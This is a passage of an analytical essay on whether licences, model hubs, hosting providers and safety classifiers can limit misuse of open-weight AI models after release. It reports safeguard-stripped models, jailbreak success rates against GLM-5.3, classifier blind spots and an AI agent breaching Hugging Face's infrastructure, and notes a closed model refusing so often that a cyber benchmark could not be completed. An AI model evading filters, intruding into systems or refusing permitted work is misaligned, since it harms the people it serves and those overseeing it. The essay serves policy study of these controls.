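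Companies do sue each other over limits on use when money is at stake. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a case in which Fastcase, a supplier of legal data, accused Alexi of breaching its licence by using a database to train and run a commercial AI product. Alexi denies any breach. The dispute is about data rather than model weights, but each side knows who the other is, and Fastcase believes it has lost business.

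Large companies don't always comply with licences. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* lists two disputes from March 2026. Anysphere, a company valued at $29.3 billion, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in its coding product Cursor without crediting it. Rakuten, a large Japanese company, released a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the licence file. Giving credit would have been easy for either company. Perhaps they didn't expect anyone to notice or thought the penalty would be small. Nobody had sued Anysphere by the end of March.

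In the best-known breach of a use restriction, Meta could identify the people involved but could do little about them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers in China, including some at institutes under the military's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. They had described it in a paper that June. The tool was meant to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Llama's policy forbids military uses, and Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

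The researchers had published under their own names, so in the decision rule from the previous section their chance of identification, q, was close to 1. Their expected loss was still tiny because L, the amount they stood to lose, was close to zero. Meta couldn't cut off their access because they already had the file. It could end their rights under the licence and tell them to delete the model, but they could ignore this. It could also sue in California, where the Llama licence requires disputes to be heard, but it would have to show that they had accepted the terms or that copyright protected the weights, and then enforce any judgment against a military institute in China.

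ChatBIT is clearer evidence of a breach than of harm. The researchers had used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue to adapt the model, and Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do. A few days after the report, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, which required an exception to its policy. The ban had presumably deterred some American contractors, whom Meta could have sued, but it had not stopped the researchers in China.

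### Licences as norms

Defenders of use restrictions reply that a rule can influence people without a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley accept that terms can signal what a developer considers acceptable, and they cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel obliged to keep a contract even if the law wouldn't enforce it. Machine-learning researchers often take such terms seriously. Some describe training a model on a competitor's outputs as stealing, and a news report said a prominent researcher had left Google over the practice. But these examples concern competition, and people who respect a rival's work are not necessarily those who would otherwise use a model for fraud.

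Chae and colleagues also don't want to rely on the courts. They suggest making people acknowledge the terms before they download a model, encouraging users to report violations, and giving developers a reputation to protect. A clear policy can also give a hub a reason to remove a model. Meta already asks for reports and lists an email address for them in the Llama 4 policy. But a report is useful only if someone sees the misuse and can tell which model was involved, which is unlikely when a person runs a model in private.

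The reply is most convincing for companies. Legal uncertainty can even help the developer, because a company may avoid a doubtful use rather than face a long and expensive case that it might have won. Some businesses that profit from misuse can also be identified and sued. San Francisco sued the website operators, and a developer with enforceable terms might have been able to do the same.

Nobody seems to have measured how much licences reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues list this as an open question and suggest comparing misuse rates between models with more and less complete terms. That would be difficult, partly because developers who write strict terms may also put more work into their models' built-in safeguards.

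## Rules of model-sharing sites

A hub can enforce its rules without suing anyone. The files sit on servers it controls, so it can delete a model the same day, even if copyright doesn't protect the weights and the uploader never read the terms. It can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, or files on other sites.

Hugging Face hosts models of every kind. By July 2026 it had about three million, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026), an AFP report. Its staff cannot examine each one closely, so much of the enforcement depends on users reporting violations.

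### What a hub can do, and to whom

The same measure can stop one person and barely inconvenience another, so the table compares each measure's effect on uploaders, casual visitors, and determined downloaders who want a particular model they don't yet have.

| Measure | Uploader | Casual searcher | Determined downloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Little effect | May decide against the model | No effect |
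| Lower visibility | Loses part of the audience | May never see the model | Little effect with a direct link |
| Gate with automatic approval | Little effect | Has to give personal details | Little effect |
| Gate with manual approval | Has to review requests | May give up waiting | Has to find an ungated copy |
| Deletion | Has to publish elsewhere | Usually goes without | Has to find another copy |
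| Account ban | Loses the account and its followers | Finds fewer models | Has to find another source |

A gate makes people request access before they can download a model. On Hugging Face, the uploader normally decides whether to gate a model. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, approval is automatic unless the uploader changes the setting, so anyone who shares their personal details gets the file. Uploaders can also reject people, download a report on who has access, and withdraw access later, though this only prevents further downloads.

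Even a gate with manual approval may not delay ordinary users for long. In one thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user who had been refused the model on the hub had already obtained it from Meta's site. In another, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone waiting for approval was advised to look for an ungated copy uploaded by another user. Neither person seems to have had bad intentions, but an attacker could follow the same advice. The developer's list of approved users therefore mostly consists of people who were willing to ask for access.

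Hugging Face has stronger measures of its own. When users flag a model as high-risk, the company can make it less visible, ask the uploader to gate it or make it private, or disable access. It can also suspend or close accounts, according to the archived policy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. But reporting a model opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page. The uploader and anyone else can presumably read it before the company acts, which may give people time to save a copy of the model.

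Deleting a model may not end other people's legal right to use it. According to ConductAtlas' *User Content License to Hugging Face*, anyone who publishes content publicly on the site gives every other user a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use and build on it. Deletion can still have a large practical effect. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible.

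### Models without safeguards on Hugging Face

Stokel-Walker, writing for Transformer, a publication about AI, investigated how Hugging Face applies its rules to models without safeguards. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, roughly 0.2% of all its models, and many were still there in November. The count leaves out any such models that uploaders didn't tag, and it doesn't show how capable the models were or how many people downloaded them.

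In early October, Hugging Face took down one derivative that its uploader explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. In November, the same uploader still had several other models on the site, including another stripped version of the same base model whose name did not mention attacks. Other uploaders were openly advertising models for offensive use, and the makers of one claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when Transformer asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

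Anthropic found in September that the base model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after its safety restrictions were removed. If the deleted version and the one that stayed up differed mainly in their descriptions, the deletion removed a description that advertised attacks but left a model with much the same capability available on the site.

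People had to accept conditions before they could download the version that stayed up. A gate like this is a useful check only if whoever runs it wants to keep some people out. This one offers little protection, because the uploader who controls it also published the model without safeguards.

### An unrestricted model or one designed for attacks

Hugging Face's policy bans content "designed to" disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access to them, as well as content that attempts to generate malicious code. The wording appears in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, an archived extract from May 2026. The ban clearly covers a model marketed for breaking into computer systems. It is less clear whether it covers a model that answers every question, including how to break into systems, because its maker may have had no particular use in mind.

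The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Transformer that the result is simply a model that answers what people ask. The developer also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language report on the investigation. The developer has an interest in saying this, and the report gives no figures to support it. But defenders do sometimes need a model that won't refuse. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure in 2026, and the safeguards on commercial models blocked some of its work on the incident, so it used an open-weight model instead. The incident doesn't show that defenders need models with every safeguard removed.

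Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals look for vulnerabilities. He also calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and thinks Hugging Face should discuss whether to offer them to everyone. Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but a public download also gives unrestricted models to people who couldn't. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits of these models don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher who feels "a bit torn", would like research into ways to customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

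A rule about purpose doesn't restrict researchers, but an uploader can often satisfy it by changing the model's name or description. A rule against all stripped models would be harder to avoid that way, since a hub could test whether a model still refuses harmful requests. But it would also deny these models to people with good reasons to use them. A hub could also vet people who want the most capable stripped models. Tse and colleagues see distribution platforms as the natural place for such checks after release. Vetting would suit a security firm that can prove who it is, but might exclude an independent researcher who can't.

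Hugging Face can act without settling the definition, because another archived clause, in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, lets it moderate content outside the listed categories. It also leaves up some models that plainly break its rules. The site forbids sexual content made without consent, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models whose file names made clear that they were for making pornographic images of female celebrities. An unclear rule therefore explains only part of the inconsistency. The number of uploads and the company's reluctance to intervene may explain some of the rest. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) described the company's approach to disputes between users and uploaders as "intervening only when necessary".

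Outside pressure could make Hugging Face less reluctant to act. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on the site and found that seven would make a fake nude of a woman from a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children then referred the matter to the European Commission, a French police reporting service and the media regulator. People used these tools as apps through the site, so closing one immediately stops everyone who relied on it, whereas deleting a model file stops only new downloads.

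### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai mainly hosts models that generate images. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 of them (15.27%) were made to reproduce a real person's likeness. These were adapters, which are small files that modify a larger model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), another study of such models, found that they overwhelmingly depicted women. It also criticised Civitai's terms for not making clear whether the site banned every depiction of a person without consent.

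The firm that handled Civitai's card payments decided to stop from 23 May 2025 because it was uncomfortable with explicit AI-generated content, according to LA Weekly. On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, even if the content was innocent. Specialist payment firms required this before they would continue talks, according to Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025). 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

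The payment companies could threaten Civitai's income, and Civitai could delete the files. The companies therefore did not need to identify the people who made or used these models, with whom they had no contract. Lessig and Kraakman described this indirect route, in which one intermediary puts pressure on another. It worked quickly on Civitai, which removed at least 50,000 models of real people.

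Many of the files survived. Users had started organising an archive earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that changes were coming, and the announcement gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions, and its policy did not explicitly ban models of real people. As with cyberattacks, the policy addressed how people used a model. Making sexual images without consent broke the rules, but someone might use a model of a politician only for satire.

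The archivists gave the files generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. People had to use a separate website, built by the archivists, to match a deleted model to its new copy. Someone who used to come across these models while browsing Civitai would probably not have known where to look, but members of the archiving group had much the same access as before.

If 50,000 models disappeared and 5,000 came back, about one in ten had reappeared on Hugging Face by the time of the report. The true share could be higher, because 404 Media could find only copies listed on the archivists' site, and the group was still uploading more. Other copies may have been on other hubs or people's own computers. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, the 5,000 could also account for much more than a tenth of the earlier use.

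Hugging Face could have looked for the copies itself. Civitai identified each model by a hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from the file, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the hashes of deleted models. Checking new uploads against such a list can catch exact copies, even renamed ones, but not altered files. Tracing altered models is much harder. Casper and colleagues say comparing two models takes little computation, but mapping the relationships between models across a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with potentially thousands of new models arriving each day.

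Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, also came under pressure from payment processors and announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic models and models of celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that people who made such models were running out of easy places to host them. Moving models to another site therefore becomes harder as more hubs adopt similar rules, but one large site that doesn't enforce them can still host many of the files.

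### Ease of discovery and scale of distribution

Deleting a model makes it harder to find, but how much harder depends on what people know. A casual searcher who doesn't know that another copy exists may give up, while someone in a group that shares links may lose only a few minutes.

A hub also provides an audience and enough storage and bandwidth to serve it. LA Weekly reported that Civitai had 23.2 million visits a month by April 2024, while the archivists' Discord chat channel had hundreds of members. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because most visitors to Civitai may have wanted something else and people outside the channel could use the archive. Even so, far fewer people probably came across the models after the ban. A smaller audience could have meant fewer abusive images even if every file had survived, but nobody seems to have measured this.

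Deleting a model therefore limits access more when it happens early. If a hub removes a model within an hour of its upload, few people may have downloaded it. After six months, the people who most wanted the model are likely to have copies, so deletion mainly affects those who would have found it later.

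## Hosting providers and companion classifiers

A hub can intervene when someone downloads a model. Hosting providers and companion classifiers can intervene later, each time someone sends the model a request, so they can still affect people after the weights have spread. If someone other than the user operates the machine running the model, that operator can read a request, refuse it or close the user's account, but a user who operates the machine can switch these controls off.

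The operator doesn't have to be an AI company. If a hospital runs a model with a filter for its staff, a nurse who uses it at work cannot remove the filter, even though anyone can download the model's weights. The nurse could still run a small model at home without a filter.

### What a hosting provider can observe

A customer of a hosting provider opens an account, accepts the terms of service and usually provides a payment method. Each request includes a key that identifies the account. The provider's server checks the key, may pass the text through a filter, runs the model and returns the reply. The provider can keep a record at every stage and close the account if it finds a breach of the terms in those records.

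Together AI is one such provider. Its terms, as archived on ConductAtlas, bar customers from generating illegal, harmful, threatening or abusive content, among other things. According to ConductAtlas, a violation may lead to immediate termination without notice. Such rules apply whichever model the customer picks, so they restrict how customers use even a model whose own licence forbids nothing. The provider also avoids most of the legal problems with model licences, because it can stop serving a customer without proving that anyone owns the weights.

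How much a provider can observe depends on what it sells. Together AI offers shared access to models it runs, dedicated hardware for a single customer, containers (packages of software) for customers' own models, and clusters of graphics processors to rent. The table shows what the company that owns the machines could technically observe in each arrangement. What it actually records depends on its policies and contracts.

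| Arrangement | Who runs the model | What the machines' owner can observe | What the owner can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared access through an API | Provider | Account, payment, prompts and replies | Filter requests, change the model, close the account |
| Customer's own model in a container | Provider and customer | Account, workload and perhaps the requests | Close the account, sometimes filter requests |
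| Rented processors | Customer | Account, payment, hours of use and network traffic | Close the account |
| Customer's own hardware | Customer | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used remote machines in this way when it tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They sent nothing to Z.ai or to any company that hosts the model, so none of these companies could have filtered or logged the tests. CAISI warns that the results might differ on those companies' services, especially for safeguards. A criminal group with enough money could do the same, although it would have to open an account with the cloud company and provide a way to pay.

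Even a provider that reads every prompt may not understand what a customer is doing. Tse and colleagues note that companies serving closed models through an API see little of how people eventually use the results. A request to find a flaw in a piece of code looks much the same whether the customer wrote the code or plans to attack it. If the customer is an app maker, the provider may know the customer's name but not the names of the app's thousands of users. If someone divides a project between three providers, each provider sees only part of it.

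Customers often rent a model for confidential work and would rather the provider didn't keep their prompts. A provider can delete the prompts and still run an automatic filter, which needs each text only for a moment. But the provider then has no record to consult if the police ask about an account six months later, and it cannot look for misuse that becomes apparent only over many requests.

The effect of a ban depends on how the provider checks identity. Someone who loses an account that requires only an email address can open another within minutes. If the provider has confirmed which company is behind the account, a ban is harder to get round, and the chance of identification (q in the decision rule) is well above zero. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting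 security flaws. Registration takes a legitimate firm some time, and may exclude people who have good reasons to use such a model but no organisation behind them. Free credits for new customers make bans less effective. Cloud companies and developers often offer these credits, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that malicious actors can misuse them.

### Why people rent large models

Most people who want to use the largest open-weight models would find it expensive to run them at home. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In the compressed format that CAISI used, each parameter takes up one byte, so the weights alone fill roughly 750 gigabytes of memory. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights do, which gives

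750 GB × 1.2 = 900 GB

An Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory and cost about $32,000 in early 2025. Seven would hold the model and cost about $224,000, not including servers, electricity and staff.

Renting is far cheaper for anyone who doesn't need the model constantly. In AISI's tests of simulated attacks on computer networks, long runs used up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A 100-million-token run on GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices, so the price of the seven processors would pay for nearly 4,900 such runs. The same run on DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, would cost $1.19.

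Low prices attract mostly ordinary customers, but they also lead some people who might misuse a model to run it on machines that someone else operates. This gives hosting providers influence they wouldn't have if everyone could run GLM-5.2 on a laptop. How many attackers need rented machines depends on the attackers' resources.

This influence may shrink as smaller models improve. Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By the same calculation, it needs about 384 gigabytes, which three H200s could hold for $96,000, less than half the hardware cost for the previous model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI nevertheless rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September 2026.

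### One permissive provider

Anyone may offer a service based on an open-weight model if the licence permits it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, and several hosting providers had it online within about a week, according to Louie in the AI newsletter *TAI #210*. Under that licence, Z.ai cannot require these providers to add a filter or check identities. A developer that keeps its weights private can choose which companies serve its model and on what terms.

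If nine providers ban a customer and a tenth doesn't screen its customers, the bans add only the trouble of finding the tenth. Because of this displacement, how hard a model is to misuse depends much less on how strict the average provider is than on the most permissive provider a person can find and pay.

Even without a provider that ignores misuse, small gaps add up for someone who is persistent. Suppose there are ten providers and each has a 90% chance of turning away a particular customer. Someone who tries one provider and then gives up fails nine times out of ten. For someone who tries all ten, the chance that every one of them refuses is

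0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so this person finds a willing provider about 65% of the time. The calculation assumes that the providers decide independently. If they all used the same filter, they would tend to refuse the same people, and persistence would help less. Providers could get a similar effect by sharing information about banned customers, though this would also spread any mistake that one of them made.

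Strict providers still hinder misuse somewhat, because a customer they turn away has to find a less strict company, open an account there and trust it with money and the text of the requests. A provider known for tolerating crime may also lose its payment service, as Civitai did, or the cloud company that rents it machines. This pressure works best when few companies are willing to replace the ones that withdraw. Competition may weaken it, because checks cost money and a provider that skips them can charge less or sign customers up faster.

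### How a companion classifier works

A companion classifier can run on the hosting provider's servers or inside an app. In August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a classifier with three billion parameters that fits on a processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Many older classifiers learn a fixed list of harmful categories during training. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that operators instead write their own policy in plain language and can change it without retraining.

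1. The operator writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. It can add an instruction about how strict to be.
2. When a user sends a prompt, the app combines it with the question and passes both to the classifier.
3. The classifier reads the combined text and calculates one number for "yes" and another for "no". The higher number marks the answer it considers more likely.
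4. The app converts the two numbers into a score between 0 and 1.
5. If the score is above a threshold set by the operator, the app blocks the prompt. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the main model.
6. The app can check the main model's reply in the same way before the user sees it.

If a is the number for "yes" and b is the number for "no", the score is

s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

For example, a = 2 and b = 0 give a score of about 0.88. An operator would block this text with a threshold of 0.5 but allow it with a threshold of 0.9. The choice of threshold depends on the product. Mistral points out that the same text could be acceptable in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

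Checking replies as well as prompts takes more computing, but it can catch dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. Checking for more policies can also take more computing. The Hugging Face page for Mistral's classifier, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, advises operators to ask about one policy at a time, so ten policies require ten passes through the classifier. Operators who want only an overall verdict can list the categories in the instruction and ask once whether the content is unsafe.

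Mistral trained the classifier to tell similar policies apart by having another language model rewrite harmless texts so that each new version broke one policy but not a closely related one.

### Reported accuracy

Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. The formula is

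F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mistral compared Shieldstral with open classifiers from OpenAI, Meta and Google, among others. The table gives some of the F1 scores on text tests, where a perfect classifier scores 100%. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Test | Shieldstral (Mistral, 3) | gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 20) | Llama Guard 4 (Meta, 12) | ShieldGemma (Google, 9) |
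|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1% | 79.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 81.4% | 84.0% | 73.9% | 78.6% |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.1% | 87.3% | 74.3% | 46.0% |
| WildGuardTest, replies | 80.4% | 80.7% | 66.8% | 34.5% |
| PolyGuard, prompts in several languages | 84.6% | 83.0% | 62.1% | 33.8% |

On VLGuard, a test that involves images, Shieldstral scored 97.7%, compared with 61.3% for Google's ShieldGemma 2 and 59.9% for Llama Guard 4.

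Mistral chose the tests and has an interest in the result, though it kept the test samples out of Shieldstral's training data. It also used a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma, and a different threshold might have suited that classifier better. The comparison is more useful for showing how much scores vary between tests. ShieldGemma scored 78.6% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so a single score is a poor guide to how well a classifier will work in a particular app.

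These tests also don't measure how well a classifier works against people trying to evade it. Mistral warns that Shieldstral can be less reliable on encoded or transliterated text and on very long documents. Because its weights are open, attackers can look for weaknesses in private. Defenders can look for them too, but operators then have to install the improved version.

### One million requests

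A classifier's F1 score on a test can mislead about its everyday performance, because harmful texts are much more common in most tests than in real traffic. Suppose an app receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
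| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 10 | 989,901 |

The classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests, but it also flags 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 112 is correct, and the F1 score for this traffic is 1.8%. On a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, the same classifier would catch 900 harmful texts and wrongly flag 10 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 94.2%.

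The effect of the false alarms depends on what the operator does with flagged requests. If the app declines to answer them, one harmless request in a hundred fails, and most users would probably put up with that. They would be less forgiving if the app closed their accounts. Having staff read all 10,089 flagged requests at a minute each would take 168 hours. With a higher threshold, the classifier would flag fewer requests for staff to read but miss more harmful ones. If the change cut false alarms to 0.1% and detection to 70%, the classifier would catch 70 harmful requests and flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

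If someone runs the same weights privately without the classifier and sends the same 100 harmful requests, the classifier catches none of them. In practice, only some of the requests might move to private copies. If half did, the app's classifier would catch about 45 of the original 100 and would still flag about 9,999 harmless requests. As attackers leave, the classifier therefore catches fewer harmful requests but inconveniences ordinary users about as much.

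A classifier is more useful to a hosting provider that counts the flags on each account than to an app that judges every request separately. If a harmless customer sends 20 requests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more flags is about 0.1%. A customer who sends 20 harmful requests, each with a 90% chance of detection, is almost certain to reach three. The provider could therefore block individual flagged requests automatically and have staff review only the accounts with several flags.

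In practice, false alarms are less independent than this. A nurse who asks about overdoses, or a security researcher who asks about malware, may set off the filter repeatedly for the same innocent reason. Such customers would make up a large part of the accounts that staff have to review. But staff can often recognise the innocent reason from the account's history, which a classifier given only one prompt doesn't have.

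### GLM with and without a service around it

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, compared GLM-5.2 with leading closed models in 2026. It found that GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only a few months on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks, which have both harmful and legitimate purposes. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark.

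GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, and less often than the other Chinese ones.

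SaferAI's tasks may have been more like CAISI's exploit tasks than CAISI's openly malicious requests, which would explain the different results. On this evidence, GLM-5.2's own refusals mostly stop people who say they are planning a crime. That includes some careless and inexperienced people, but a slightly more careful person would leave out the purpose.

Part of the gap between GLM and the American models comes from the services around them. CAISI tested the safeguards of Claude and GPT models as the public receives them, including any classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had added. It tested GLM-5.2 as bare weights on its own servers. This fairly compares what a weight holder and an ordinary Claude customer can each get, but it doesn't show how the models would compare without filters. For its separate capability tests, CAISI used versions of the newest American models with these outer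 safeguards switched off. A company that runs its own model can switch off the filter for one trusted customer and keep it on for everyone else.

Z.ai can put filters around GLM on its own service, but The Next Web points out that they no longer apply once someone runs the weights on other hardware. Another hosting provider doesn't receive Z.ai's filters with the model, though it could add its own.

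Z.ai planned to use the two-week delay before it published GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, later used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in simulated tests, with success rates from 64% to 100% depending on the test. The same techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the contrast, but CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 also suggest that these models' refusals leave much misuse unblocked.

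Controlling a service doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. These jailbreaks work on many kinds of request, though both companies can still patch them.

### What hosts and classifiers prevent

Much of the case for these controls concerns people who don't intend any harm. Tse and colleagues note that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company can do this by accident when it adapts a model to its own work. A companion classifier has its own weights, which stay the same when the company changes the main model. If a retailer trains a model on its customer emails and this weakens its refusals, the classifier can still block dangerous advice to a distressed customer.

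Hosting providers can also correct faults for people who would never install an update themselves. When a provider replaces a flawed model, every customer using the shared version gets the correction at once. Providers can also add watermarks or other labels to AI-generated content, but someone who runs the weights locally can leave them out.

Both controls also help against casual misuse. The hobbyist in the earlier example would give up a project worth $500 if it cost $800. If an app's filter blocks the request and the alternative is to set up a model privately, the hobbyist may decide it isn't worth the effort. The filter doesn't have to be perfect, since someone with little at stake may stop after two or three failures. The filter works less well if the same search also turns up an app without one.

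App makers need a default they can use without building a safety team. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a firm that runs GLM-5.2 itself has to manage access, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement. A small company may not know how to do all of this. Shieldstral is free, and its licence allows commercial use. The company can start with a broad question about unsafe content and add more specific policies as it learns what its users ask for.

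The default helps only if people adopt it. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says the company offers no hosted version of Shieldstral, so each operator has to run the classifier on its own machines. At one point in 2026, Hugging Face counted 166 downloads over the previous month, and none of the hosting providers that work with the site offered it. The number of people covered could be much larger, because one download can protect an app with a million users. But a small app maker that rents its main model would still need to set up a separate machine for the classifier. If hosting providers ran a classifier by default and let customers with a good reason adjust it, app makers who had never thought about safeguards would have one from the start.

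## Which attackers the static-defender claim is about

People who use the static-defender claim to judge post-release controls may mean either of two things.

- **Existence reading:** at least one attacker exists whom no post-release control stops.
- **Margin reading:** no post-release control changes how many attackers succeed.

The existence reading is almost certainly true, because it is met by anyone who already has the weights, hardware and skill, and whom nobody can identify. The margin reading is much stronger and does not follow from it. Suppose 10,100 people would otherwise succeed in misusing a model, and 6,000 of them give up when a hub deletes the ready-modified copies. The other 4,100 still succeed, so the existence reading is true even though the margin reading is false.

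Taken literally, the margin reading is false if a control deters even one hobbyist. A more defensible version is that the controls stop too few attackers to matter. That is a claim about actual people, and the mathematical argument for the static-defender claim can't settle it because that argument concerns only whether an uncovered attack exists.

### How arguments slide between the readings

In November 2024, after the report that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, the Transformer article *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* argued that Meta could not stop anyone from misusing its models. It cited a study in which removing Llama 2's safety training cost $200, and research that found Llama 2-based hacking tools on the dark web. This is good evidence for the existence reading. But the article concluded that Meta's guardrails and policies were "simply theatre", which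 would be fair only if they changed almost nobody's behaviour. It gave no evidence about people who gave up or never tried, though such people are hard to find.

Supporters of open release make a similar leap. *Model Panic*, a 2026 article from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, discusses Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave to only a few organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code by using older open-weight models together. The article infers that restricting one model does not contain the capability, and that treating openness as the threat "does nothing to address any risk".

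However, Vidoc and Aisle are specialists. Their results show that some skilled people could manage without Mythos, but not that everyone who might have misused it could. Mythos is a closed model, so restricting it was not a post-release control, but the same inference often appears in arguments about open weights. The R Street Institute also asks whether a restriction controls a capability or only who can use it easily. If many would-be attackers could use the capability only when it was easy, a restriction could still stop many of them.

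MacCarthy quotes a shorter version from the AI reporter Tony Peng, who wrote that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". Some would, but being able to download a large model doesn't mean being able to run it, and Peng writes as if all bad actors were equally able to do both.

People in computer security have long made this mistake. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research describes the field's usual threat model. One attacker, Mallory, tries every possible attack on one defender, Alice, until something works. Alice has to block every attack, so blocking nine out of ten is no better than blocking none. Herley accepts this model for a single pair but points out that it can't describe everyone. If two billion internet users faced two million attackers, each attacker would have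 a thousand users to target, so most users could not have a Mallory who never gave up. According to Allodi and colleagues, most cyber risk management nevertheless assumes that an attacker may exploit every weakness present.

Accepting the existence reading does not require accepting the margin reading. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and conclude that developers should try to make harmful retraining difficult. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

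### Determination and ability

Arguments about "determined" attackers often assume that they are also capable. Determination is the most time, effort and money someone would spend to get a result. How much they would need to spend depends on their ability, which includes their skill, funds, equipment and contacts. Under the decision rule described earlier, a person goes ahead if they need to spend less than the most they would be willing to.

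The table gives invented hours of work for four people. A new control adds 5 hours for someone skilled and 300 hours for someone who first has to learn how to get around it.

| Person | Would spend | Needs before the control | Needs after the control | Effect of the control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
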